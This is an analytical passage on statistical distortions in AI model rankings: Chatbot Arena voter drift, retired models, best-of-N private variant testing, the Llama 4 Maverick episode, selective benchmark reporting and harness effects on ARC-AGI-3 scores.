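Visitors have become harder to satisfy. Chen and colleagues looked at 1.26 million votes comparing models whose versions did not change. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Across the whole site, the share hardly changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, because the models were improving too.

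The rise remained when the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of prompts and for changes to the website. It also appeared among returning voters, identified by network address, and newcomers who arrived later were harsher in their first recorded vote. Meeting a strong model did not make people harsher in their next battle, so Arena's extra sampling of leading models probably doesn't make voters harsher immediately.

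Between January and August 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that relative judgements of the models held steady.

Rating gaps can still shrink, because a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model. For example, if the stronger model keeps winning two-thirds of decisive votes while their share of all votes falls from 70% to 56%, its score drops from 61.7% to 59.3% and its lead falls from about 83 points to 66. The same rating gap then reflects a larger difference in decisive votes than before, much as compression changed the meaning of low FIDE ratings.

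Abstention might explain part of the trend. The log includes only people who chose to vote, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If satisfied visitors gradually stopped voting, "both are bad" would make up more of the recorded votes even if nobody's standards had risen. Following returning voters does not rule this out, since the same person may vote after some battles and not others. The data also end in August 2024, so they cannot show whether standards have risen since.

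### Models that Arena retires

Arena may retire a model because the public can no longer use it, because a newer version exists, or because several developers offer cheaper models with higher scores. Retiring a model is selection by player. The third reason depends on earlier results, but those results stay in the record, so the decision is ignorable, just as a chess player's decision to stop after a loss is. A model that Arena retires after an unlucky run will still keep a score that is too low, because no new votes will correct the score.

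Singh and colleagues found that by April 2025 Arena had retired 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, by cutting their sampling to almost nothing. Arena's official list of retired models had only 47 entries. (Some models must be in both groups, since the two add up to more than 243.) Retirement was common among all types of model, affecting 80% of proprietary models, 88% of models with downloadable weights and 89% of fully open-source models.

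Arena responded by promising to mark retired models clearly, and its current policy refers to a public list of all of them.

Singh and colleagues used two simulations to show how retirement might distort ratings. In the first, four models competed in 1,000 battles mostly on one type of task, then 1,000 mostly on another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type but 20% on the second. When D was retired halfway through, A and D ranked lower, and B and C higher, than when all four models played throughout.

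For example, if B and D play equal numbers of battles on each task, B's two win rates against D average 55%, which gives B a 35-point lead. If D plays only on the first task, B's lead is 382 points, and this error also shifts the other models' ratings in the fit.

Arena's prompts have changed over time, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, according to the audit. The simulation shows that retiring models can reorder a leaderboard, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because few real models are likely to differ as sharply between tasks as the simulated ones.

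The second simulation used 2,000 battles among seven models with known strengths. The fit ranked the models correctly when any two could meet, but it put the four weakest in the wrong order when the researchers allowed only certain pairings.

A complete split is unlikely on Arena. It still counts battles with retired models, so retiring a model cannot break an existing chain. A new model would be cut off only if it never battled any model connected to the older ones. Long chains are a more realistic problem. If five links separate a new model from an old one, and each link rests on 1,000 decisive votes between equally strong models, the estimated rating gap has a standard error of about 25 points, compared with 11 for a single link.

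### How retired models differ from unrecorded chess players

Arena's current selection of models contains few weak competitors, as did the FIDE list when its floor was 2200. But FIDE had little or no record of most players below the floor, whereas Arena has at least a thousand votes for nearly every model it has listed. A public model also does not need a minimum score to enter, so Arena has no equivalent of the newcomers who cleared FIDE's floor by luck.

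Retiring weak models can shift the published scores if Arena holds their average fixed, but not if it holds one model's score fixed, as Chiang and colleagues did in 2024. Arena does not specify in its current policy what it holds fixed.

With a fixed average, the shift could be large. Suppose Arena set the average of all 243 models at 1000, and the 205 retired models averaged 50 points below that. If Arena then dropped the retired models and set the average of the remaining 38 at 1000, every remaining score would fall by 205 × 50/38, or about 270 points. Keeping the retired models in the average would avoid this drop, but each strong new model would still lower the older scores. Adding twenty models averaging 1200 would lower every existing score by about 15 points, even though the older models had not changed.

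## Publishing the best of several private model variants

Arena lets developers withdraw unreleased models. Before a launch, a developer usually has several variants of a model, which differ in training data, settings or random seed. It can enter these variants in battles under invented names, compare their scores and release the one it prefers. Arena then publishes only the released model's score. A developer that always releases the highest-scoring variant is using best-of-N selection, where N is the number of variants it tested.

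The private variants resemble the newcomers of the 1980s who got onto FIDE's list only if their first nine games went well. But a variant has to beat the developer's other variants rather than reach a fixed minimum rating, so the score it needs rises as the developer tests more of them.

### How far the highest of N scores is too high

If a developer enters the same model N times under different names, sampling noise will give the copies slightly different scores even though they are equally strong. The highest of several noisy scores usually overstates the true strength of the model that received it, an effect called the winner's curse.

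The higher of two copies' scores equals the average of the two scores plus half the distance between them. If each score has a standard error of σ, the average distance is 1.13σ, so the higher score is on average 0.56σ too high.

For larger N, let F(x) be the probability that a single score is below x. The highest score is below x only if all N scores are, which has probability F(x)^N. Because F(x)^N is smaller than F(x), the highest score tends to exceed a single score. Singh and colleagues use this argument to prove that the highest of two or more scores is too high on average whenever the scores contain noise.

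The next table assumes that the noise is normally distributed, no votes are ties, and the opponents are equally strong. Under these assumptions, σ is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000.

| Identical copies tested | Average excess of the highest score | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 points | 10 points |
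| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 25 points | 14 points |

The excess grows slowly with N. Four copies give half the excess of 27, and going from 27 to 50 adds less than 2 points when each copy has 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues use a simpler formula, σ√(2 ln N), which gives 17.7 points for 50 copies with 3,000 votes each. This formula gives an upper limit, which the true average approaches only for very large N. For two copies, it gives about twice the correct figure.

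The error from best-of-N selection shrinks as votes accumulate, while the error from hiding losses does not. A club player who hides half of their losses ends up 120 points too high however many games they play. In best-of-N selection, the record includes every vote for the chosen copy, and the score is too high only because the developer would have discarded the whole record if it had been less favourable. With 30,000 votes per copy, the best of 27 would be only about 4 points too high.

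### Separating luck from real differences

Real variants are not identical. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true strengths around the family average. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), because true differences and noise both spread them out. On average, the share of the winner's lead over the family average that reflects real strength is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

and the rest is luck. The same arithmetic showed how far a newcomer's first chess rating was likely to be wrong.

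Suppose 27 variants receive 3,000 votes each and τ is 20 points. The observed scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points. The highest of 27 scores is 2.00 standard deviations above the average, so the winner appears to be 42 points better than the average variant. Real differences account for 400/440, or 91%, of the variance in scores, so about 38 points of that lead are real and the other 4 are luck. If Arena tested the winner again using only new votes, its lead would fall from 42 points to 38 on average, and more testing would not reduce it further.

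| Variants tested (τ = 20, 3,000 votes each) | Winner's apparent lead over the family average | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 47 | 43 | 4 |

Luck adds much less to the winner's score here than the 13 points it adds with 27 identical copies, because when the variants differ, the winner usually wins by being better. About 13 points is therefore the most that luck can add on average with this many variants and votes. The total gain has no such limit, because it grows with τ.

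When tests are short, luck accounts for more of the winner's apparent lead. With 300 votes per variant, σ is 20 points, as large as τ. The winner of 27 would then appear to lead by 57 points, but the real gain would be only 28, down from 38, because the developer would be worse at picking the best variant.

If Arena pools new votes with old ones, the inflation from selecting a lucky variant shrinks only gradually. Arena says it used to list a model tested before release once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so the votes that decided the selection also counted towards the published score. The best of 27 identical copies would have entered the list about 16 points too high. It would still have been 8 points too high after another 2,000 votes, and less than 2 after another 18,000. A popular model can collect that many votes quickly, but its launch announcement will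 still show the initial score.

### The private variants before Llama 4

Singh and colleagues estimated how often developers used private testing. They began each battle they collected in early 2025 by asking the anonymous models who they were, and voted only for ties to avoid disturbing the ratings. They used the answers to attribute 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Small developers such as Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images.

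Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, soon after these tests. In the abstract of their conference paper, Singh and colleagues no longer name the company, but they report that one provider tested 27 private variants before one of its models appeared in second place.

The count depends on the models' descriptions of themselves, which are not always reliable. Some experimental systems built by Arena's own team answered that they were ChatGPT, and NVIDIA's private models mentioned Meta because NVIDIA had built them on Llama. The researchers had only one to four answers each for seven of the 27 Meta variants. They may also have missed variants that rarely appeared in battles. Arena did not dispute the count in its reply.

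Even if the count is exact, Meta may not have picked the best of 27 rival candidates. It launched two models that day, and some of the variants may have been drafts that improved on earlier ones. The unreleased variants' scores are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether Meta chose the highest. The example of 27 variants with 3,000 votes each therefore illustrates what such testing could achieve but does not estimate what Meta gained.

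Singh and colleagues suspect that private testing began earlier. A Google Gemini model took first place on Arena on 14 November 2024. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o overtook it on 20 November, and another Gemini model regained the lead a day later. The researchers argue that Google could hardly have developed a new model in that time and must have been testing several variants. This is plausible, though Google could also have had a single successor ready and waited for a good moment to release it.

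### A simulation and two live tests

Singh and colleagues estimated the effect of private testing by simulating a family of variants with an average strength of 1200 and recording the highest score as the number of variants rose to 50. A summary in their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants, but the detailed text and the appendix give it as about 50 points for 20 variants. The two figures cannot come from the same simulation, because testing more variants cannot reduce the expected maximum. The scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points to produce the first figure and about 27 to produce the second. The second is more credible because the appendix explains how the researchers reached it, but it still depends on how much they assumed the variants to differ.

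The researchers had no access to the scores of other companies' private variants, so they ran two live tests with Cohere's models. One test used the identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B that showed the size of Arena's sampling noise. The other used two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that Cohere had considered releasing. The table gives the half-widths of the confidence intervals in brackets.

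| Models tested | Lower score | Higher score | Difference | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 17 | 4 |
| Different versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 38 | 9 |

For the identical copies, the higher score was 8.5 points above the average of the two. The noise in these scores would produce an average excess of about 6 points, so the result is close to what the theory predicts.

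The other pair is only slightly better evidence of real differences. The 38-point gap has a standard error of about 17 points, and two equally strong models would differ by at least this much about 3% of the time. The true gap could be anything from about 4 to 72 points. Singh and colleagues also describe the two scores as the highest and lowest they obtained, and if they picked the pair after seeing several scores, the evidence is weaker. Taken at face value, the gap implies a τ of about 24 points, so the 20 in the worked example is reasonable. But one pair of variants from one company cannot show how much Meta's or Google's variants differed.

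### Arena's reply

Arena's first objection was that the simulation drew random numbers from a normal distribution whose variance the researchers had chosen, and that this variance determined the result. The paper does describe simulated battles and a Bradley–Terry fit, but the objection is still reasonable. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, the winner's apparent lead is 47 points if τ is 20 and 91 points if τ is 40. The only input specific to Arena in either calculation is the amount of voting noise.

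Arena then ran its own simulation with identical variants and starting values based on real votes. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a short technical note on the simulation, Arena's team called the differences negligible and an order of magnitude smaller than the 100 points it understood the researchers to be claiming. In its public reply, Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

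This agrees well with the theory. The table above gives 14 points for 50 identical copies, but it leaves out draws, which reduce the noise. If 36% of votes are draws, as in the Arena log that Chen and colleagues analysed, σ falls from 6.3 to 5.1 points and the expected excess falls from 14.3 to 11.4 points.

Arena also argued that even these 11 points disappear because new users keep voting on a released model, so any lasting gain must come from a better model. In its view, helping developers find their best variant is part of a benchmark's job, and the public benefits because developers release the variant that people prefer. Arena also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped.

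Finally, Arena denied favouring large companies. In March 2024 it had published its policy on testing unreleased models, and it let developers submit as many variants as they liked, if Arena had the capacity. Large laboratories test more variants because they build more models. Arena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as companies such as xAI and OpenAI.

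Arena is right about luck. The formula for identical variants in the appendix to Singh and colleagues' paper gives a gain of 17.7 points that vanishes as votes accumulate. A gain of 11 points can still matter on launch day. Around the Aya models' scores, neighbouring models were about 4 points apart, so 11 points would have moved a model up about three places in a list sorted by score. The effect on official ranks is smaller because Arena also considers confidence intervals when it assigns them.

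### What counts as bias

Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena mainly about the part of the winner's lead that isn't due to luck. In the worked example, Singh and colleagues would count all 42 points as an advantage gained through selection, and they write that this advantage remains however many votes Arena collects. Arena would count only the 4 points due to luck as bias and the other 38 as evidence of a better model.

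Arena's answer suits someone choosing between released models. If the released variant really is 38 points stronger than the others, its users benefit from that strength no matter how many variants the developer discarded.

The same score can mislead someone comparing developers. Suppose developer A's model family has an average strength of 1200 and developer B's has an average of 1220, with a τ of 20 in both. A tests 27 variants and releases the best, while B releases one without testing others. On average, A's released model has a score of 1242 and a true strength of 1238, while B's has a score and a true strength of 1220. The leaderboard correctly ranks A's released model higher, even though B's models are stronger on average. If B had also tested 27 variants, it could have released one with a true strength of 1258.

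Singh and colleagues found a similar reversal in a second simulation, where a weaker model family overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could test privately. They add that developers often finish training with several candidates that are good at different tasks. A developer with Arena scores for these candidates can choose between them without having to guess which one Arena's visitors will like.

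### Unequal access

It therefore matters whether all developers could test in the same way. Singh and colleagues write that Cohere learned of the practice only after asking Arena in November 2024 why one of its models appeared in so few battles, and they believe few developers knew about it. Arena's public policy did cover unreleased models, but in its reply Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests the earlier wording had not made this clear. However, Cohere's own nine tests show that Arena did not limit private testing to the largest companies when others asked for it.

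Even if every laboratory were allowed to publish the best of several private variants, those that could afford more variants would gain more. In the worked example, a laboratory that can afford two variants gains 12 points and one that can afford 27 gains 42. Most of this 30-point difference is real, because the best of 27 variants is usually a stronger model than the best of two. The difference reflects the developer's budget as well as the quality of its methods.

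Private variants also bring in data. Singh and colleagues report that going from one variant to three raised the share of prompts they could collect from 5.9% to 19.4%. This adds to the advantage that large developers already have from frequent sampling.

### Unpublished variants

In its first response, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases, which stops developers from just reporting the highest score they received. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this disappointing because a developer can choose which model to release after seeing the scores. The rule prevents a company from publishing one variant's score for another, but the company can still release whichever variant scored highest.

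Willison wanted the top model on the leaderboard to have a footnote stating how many variants its developer had tested and what they had all scored. Listing the discarded variants would leave the winner's score about the same, since none of its votes is missing, but it would help readers interpret that score. If a model at 1242 is the only one its developer tested, 1242 is a fair estimate of its strength. But it might also be the best of 27 identical copies with a true strength of about 1229. The published score and its confidence interval would look the same in both cases.

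The full list would also show how consistently a developer produces strong models. If 27 variants all score between 1230 and 1242, they are all strong, but if most score around 1200, the winner may have scored higher because of a feature that happened to suit Arena's visitors.

### Scores that reflect visitors' taste

A model can have a real advantage on Arena that is of little use elsewhere. Willison mentions that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well there. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, concluding that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, not how well models handle long tasks with real consequences. It bases this conclusion mainly on Singh and colleagues' findings and presents no new measurements on this point.

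Suppose that only a quarter of the variance in the variants' true Arena strength comes from qualities that also help in other uses, and the rest comes from unrelated qualities such as tone or layout. By the formula for luck and real strength, only about 10 of the winner's 38 real points would then carry over. The other 28 would reflect a genuine preference among Arena's visitors, so collecting more Arena votes would not remove them.

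The more variants a developer tests, the more it selects for this taste, even if it doesn't intend to. Arena's argument that a lasting gain must come from a better model is therefore correct only if "better" means better liked by Arena's voters. Whether this matters depends on how closely their preferences match those of other users.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Llama 4 Maverick, one of the two models that Meta released in April 2025, shows how much two versions of a model can differ. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost and gave an Arena score of 1417, which it attributed to "an experimental chat version". The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Maverick quickly took second place on Arena.

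People who downloaded Maverick noticed that it behaved differently from the model on Arena. *Llama 4*, an Interconnects newsletter post on the launch, called the results "fake" because Meta had not released the model that earned them. Arena responded on 8 April in a statement reproduced in Willison (2025). It said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to update its policy and added the released version to the site.

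By 12 April the released Maverick ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In the published battles, the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Its rank fell only from second to fifth when Arena applied style control, which adjusts the ratings for features such as length and formatting, so these features explain only part of the gap between the two versions. The experimental version may also have had advantages that style control does not adjust for, such as a friendlier tone.

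The fall of 30 places may make the released model look worse than it was. The Decoder notes that score differences between models were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Both results suggest the model was respectable but well short of second place.

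Best-of-N selection alone does not explain this case, because luck could not have kept a model that belonged in 32nd place near the top through thousands of votes. More votes for the experimental version would have made its score more precise without measuring the released model. The case also undermines Arena's argument that private testing helps the public find the best model, because the public could not use the version that had scored well. About three weeks after listing a version that Meta had not released, Arena gave an assurance that it publishes scores only for released models.

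Meta had some grounds for its defence. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled this one as experimental. But Meta did not explain that the score did not apply to the model people could download. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions and blamed uneven results on services that were still setting the models up. Such setup problems might explain some complaints about the released model, but not why Meta advertised another model's score.

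Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him more fully, as saying that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

Choosing a different variant for each benchmark produces a larger gain than choosing one variant for all of them. Suppose a developer has 10 variants whose scores on five benchmarks vary independently. If it reports the best variant on each benchmark, the five scores will average 1.54 standard deviations above the family average. If it has to choose the one variant with the best overall average, that variant's scores will average only 0.69 standard deviations above the family average. Each of the five higher scores may be an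 accurate measurement of some variant, but no single variant achieved all five.

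## Which benchmark results AI developers choose to report

Arena publishes its own scores, but AI developers run many other benchmarks themselves and decide which results to announce. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A launch announcement might show that a new model solves 71% of a benchmark's tasks and its closest rival 68%. Both numbers can be accurate, but the comparison still depends on which benchmarks the developer shows, which version of the model it tests, what software it runs the model in, how many attempts it allows and which rivals it includes.

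Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. It scores 60% if only the first attempt counts, but 97% if the best of four independent attempts counts. If the developer instead runs the whole benchmark five times and the results have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best run will be about 1.2 points above the model's average. Choosing which rival to compare the model with has a similar effect. Among five equally good rivals whose scores have a standard error of 2 points, the lowest score is on average 2.3 points below their true level.

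According to Yann LeCun, Llama 4's developers used different models for different benchmarks, which is an example of choosing which version of a model to test. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) discusses this alongside a case in which a developer had paid for the benchmark. At the end of 2024, OpenAI advertised its o3 model with a score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems that the research organisation Epoch AI had commissioned from mathematicians. OpenAI had funded this work, and the two organisations had agreed to keep the partnership secret until o3's release. They had agreed only verbally that OpenAI would not train the model on the problems.

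Branford and Kraft call both cases warning signals, but accept that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove. Readers who knew about the secret funding would have had a reason to wait for o3's results on a benchmark with no link to OpenAI, although the funding does not show that the reported score was wrong.

### Reporting eight benchmarks out of twenty

Suppose a developer tests its new model and an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks, and the difference between their scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. (This is about the standard deviation for two models that each have a 70% chance of answering any of 500 questions correctly, if their errors are independent.) The expected average difference over all 20 benchmarks is zero. But the eight largest of 20 normally distributed values are on average 0.93 standard deviations above the mean,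 so if the developer reports only its eight most favourable benchmarks, the new model appears to lead by an average of 2.8 points.

| Benchmarks reported out of 20 | Average lead of the new model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 points |
| 4 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0 |

The new model has an 87% chance of being ahead on at least eight of the benchmarks, which would let the developer publish a table showing a win on every line. A reader who took those eight for a random sample would calculate a standard error of 3/√8, or 1.1 points, and conclude that a lead of 2.8 points was very unlikely to be luck. Even a model that was actually 2 points worse than its rival would show an average lead of 0.8 points across those eight.

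This lead comes from luck, so new questions on the same eight subjects would remove it. But if the 3-point differences are real, and the models are better at different subjects, the new model will still lead by 2.8 points on those eight after any amount of testing, while trailing by 1.9 points on the 12 that the developer left out.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found signs that some developers' models specialise in different tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Each company could therefore make its models look stronger than the other's by choosing suitable benchmarks, even if chance did not affect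 the scores.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, an AI agent plays unfamiliar games and must work out their rules and goals. The harness, the software that connects the model to the games, determines what the model can remember from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model selects notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that the developer built for its own models.

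A dispute over these features began in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI turned on the two features and raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI argued that commercial developers tune a harness to each model's features and quirks, while ARC-AGI-3 used a deliberately generic one. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, replied that a standard approach keeps comparisons fair. The two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an outdated interface for OpenAI's model.

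When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score without naming the harness.

Many people compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That comparison suggests a gain of 92 points. When both models use the Standard harness, the gain is 55 points, which is still very large. The other 37 points come from changing the harness.

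The 99.9% was also the highest of six scores, one for each level of reasoning effort that ARC Prize tried. Reporting the highest score made little difference with the Provider Adapter, where the six averaged 98.3%. With the Standard harness, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so readers would also need to know the reasoning level.

By November the harness could change which company's model came first. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, with one figure per model and without naming the harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% came with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the same harness,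 according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

| Model | Standard harness | Higher published score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test, public games) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% (harness not stated) |

Claude Fable 5.2 is 9 points ahead with the Standard harness but 2 points behind in the list of higher scores. Its 97.7% presumably also came from an adapted harness.

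The adapted score is more informative for customers who use OpenAI's own software, because they get the extra features. The standard score is more useful for comparing models under the same conditions, provided that the harness gives no model an advantage. Comparing one model's adapted score with another's standard score is misleading. ARC Prize has promised to report both kinds of score on its leaderboard with clear labels.

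### How rarely scores have a second source

The effect of the harness is visible because ARC Prize ran both tests and published the results. Most benchmark scores, however, come from only one source. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined about 102,000 results from leaderboards, testing software and other contributors, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs with at least one score, 98.2% had results from only one party.

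Developers were the sole source for only 15.1% of the results on benchmarks for AI agents, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The 98.2% therefore measures how rarely anyone checks a score, and is a poor measure of how often developers grade their own models. Outsiders check scores less often for agents, whose scores can depend heavily on the harness.

When several parties did report on the same pair, their scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of cases. Among 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, the share was 52%. These figures use different groupings, so it is hard to say how common disagreement is. The 5% threshold also does not account for sampling noise, and one cannot tell from a disagreement which score was too favourable.

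Differences in test conditions could explain many of the disagreements, but readers often cannot check. Reuel and colleagues looked for a few basic settings that anyone repeating a test would need, such as the maximum length of an answer. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the results. For the 180 pairs with reports from both the developer and a third party, the developers' reports contained none of these settings, while the third parties' reports contained 16.6% of them on average. Some settings may have been in the original documents and lost on the way into the database, but readers who rely on the collected scores still cannot see them.

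### Comparing reported and unreported benchmarks

If developers choose benchmarks that flatter their models, or train their models to do well on the benchmarks they report, models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. Ho and colleagues tested this prediction with a formula like the Bradley–Terry model, in which benchmarks take the place of opponents:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

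Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting the formula to many scores puts all the models and benchmarks on one scale, even though no model has taken every test. On this scale, the capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

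The researchers counted a benchmark as reported if at least one of eight large developers had ever published a result on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tended to be newer and harder. From these they took the nine reported and ten unreported benchmarks with results for the most models, and estimated each model's capability twice, once from each group. They put the two sets of estimates on the same scale by using a shared benchmark as an anchor, and repeated the calculation with different anchors.

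On average, models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. This gap equals about 2.6 months of progress and is almost as large as the 0.14 units between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor. Depending on the anchor, between 10% and 37% of the random divisions produced a gap at least as large, with an average of 22%, so the result was not statistically significant.

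The test could still have missed a sizeable effect. Its average p-value of 0.22 implies that random divisions produce gaps with a standard deviation of roughly 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counted gaps in both directions. A measured gap would therefore be significant at the 5% level only if it reached about 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress. The test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress. The ten most capable models were all within about 0.2 units of one another, so a boost too small to detect could change their order if some developers gained more from it than others.

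A boost shared by all developers would be undetectable, whatever its size. Suppose every model performs on a reported benchmark as if it were 0.3 units more capable than it is. Adding 0.3 to every model's capability C has the same effect as subtracting 0.3 from the benchmark's difficulty D, so the fit would produce a lower difficulty estimate and leave the capability estimates unchanged. For the same reason, chess players' hidden losses can't be detected if every player hides the same share.

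The definition of a reported benchmark also hides the kind of selection in the earlier example. If eight developers each independently report a random eight of 20 benchmarks, the chance that none of them reports a given benchmark is 0.6^8, or 1.7%. Nearly all 20 would count as reported, even though each developer left out 12.

Many of the scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which include results that developers may have preferred to leave out. This makes the capability estimates more reliable, but it also means the comparison mainly tests whether developers tune their models to the benchmarks they report. It also can't detect a favourable choice of settings well, because the researchers used the highest score when a model had several from different settings.

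The study is therefore reasonable evidence against selective reporting boosting scores by an average of a year's progress. It does not show that developers report good and bad results equally, and the small gap it found was in the direction selective reporting would produce.

### When silence is bad news

In principle, readers could discourage selective reporting by assuming the worst about missing results. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how this assumption can lead sellers to disclose everything they know about a product.

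Suppose every developer has tested its model on the same benchmark, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If readers assume that any unreported score is 50, the average, every developer that scored higher gains by publishing. The unreported scores then lie between 0 and 50 and average 25. Once readers realise this, developers with scores above 25 publish too, and the average of the rest falls to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

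The argument holds only if readers know that the developer has a score. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that some sellers will withhold information if others have none and buyers can't tell the two groups apart. A developer with a bad score can therefore stay silent and pass for one that never ran the test.

Let q be the probability that a developer has run the test, and t the score that readers expect from a model whose developer is silent. Developers publish scores above t and withhold scores below it. The silent group consists of untested models, which average 50, and tested models with scores below t, which average t/2. Readers' expectations are correct if

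t = [(1 − q) × 50 + q × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − q) + q × (t/100)]

The solution is t = 100 × r/(1 + r), where r = √(1 − q).

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Scores withheld | Models with no published score | Share of those with a hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | below 33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | below 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | below 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 100% | none | 0% | – |

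If developers run the test 75% of the time, the published scores average 67, although the average for all models is 50. Readers in this example correctly estimate that models without published scores average 33 as a group. But they underrate the untested models, which average 50, and overrate those with hidden scores, which average 17.

AI benchmarks are closer to Dye's case than to full unravelling. Reuel and colleagues' collection has scores for only 1.4% of its about 3.7 million possible pairs of models and benchmarks. Most of the other pairs were probably never tested, because nobody had a reason to run the test. A missing score is more informative when all of a developer's rivals report that benchmark, since the developer has almost certainly tried it too.

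Developers also leave out good results. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, but Ho and colleagues classed it as a benchmark that none of the eight developers, including Google, had reported.

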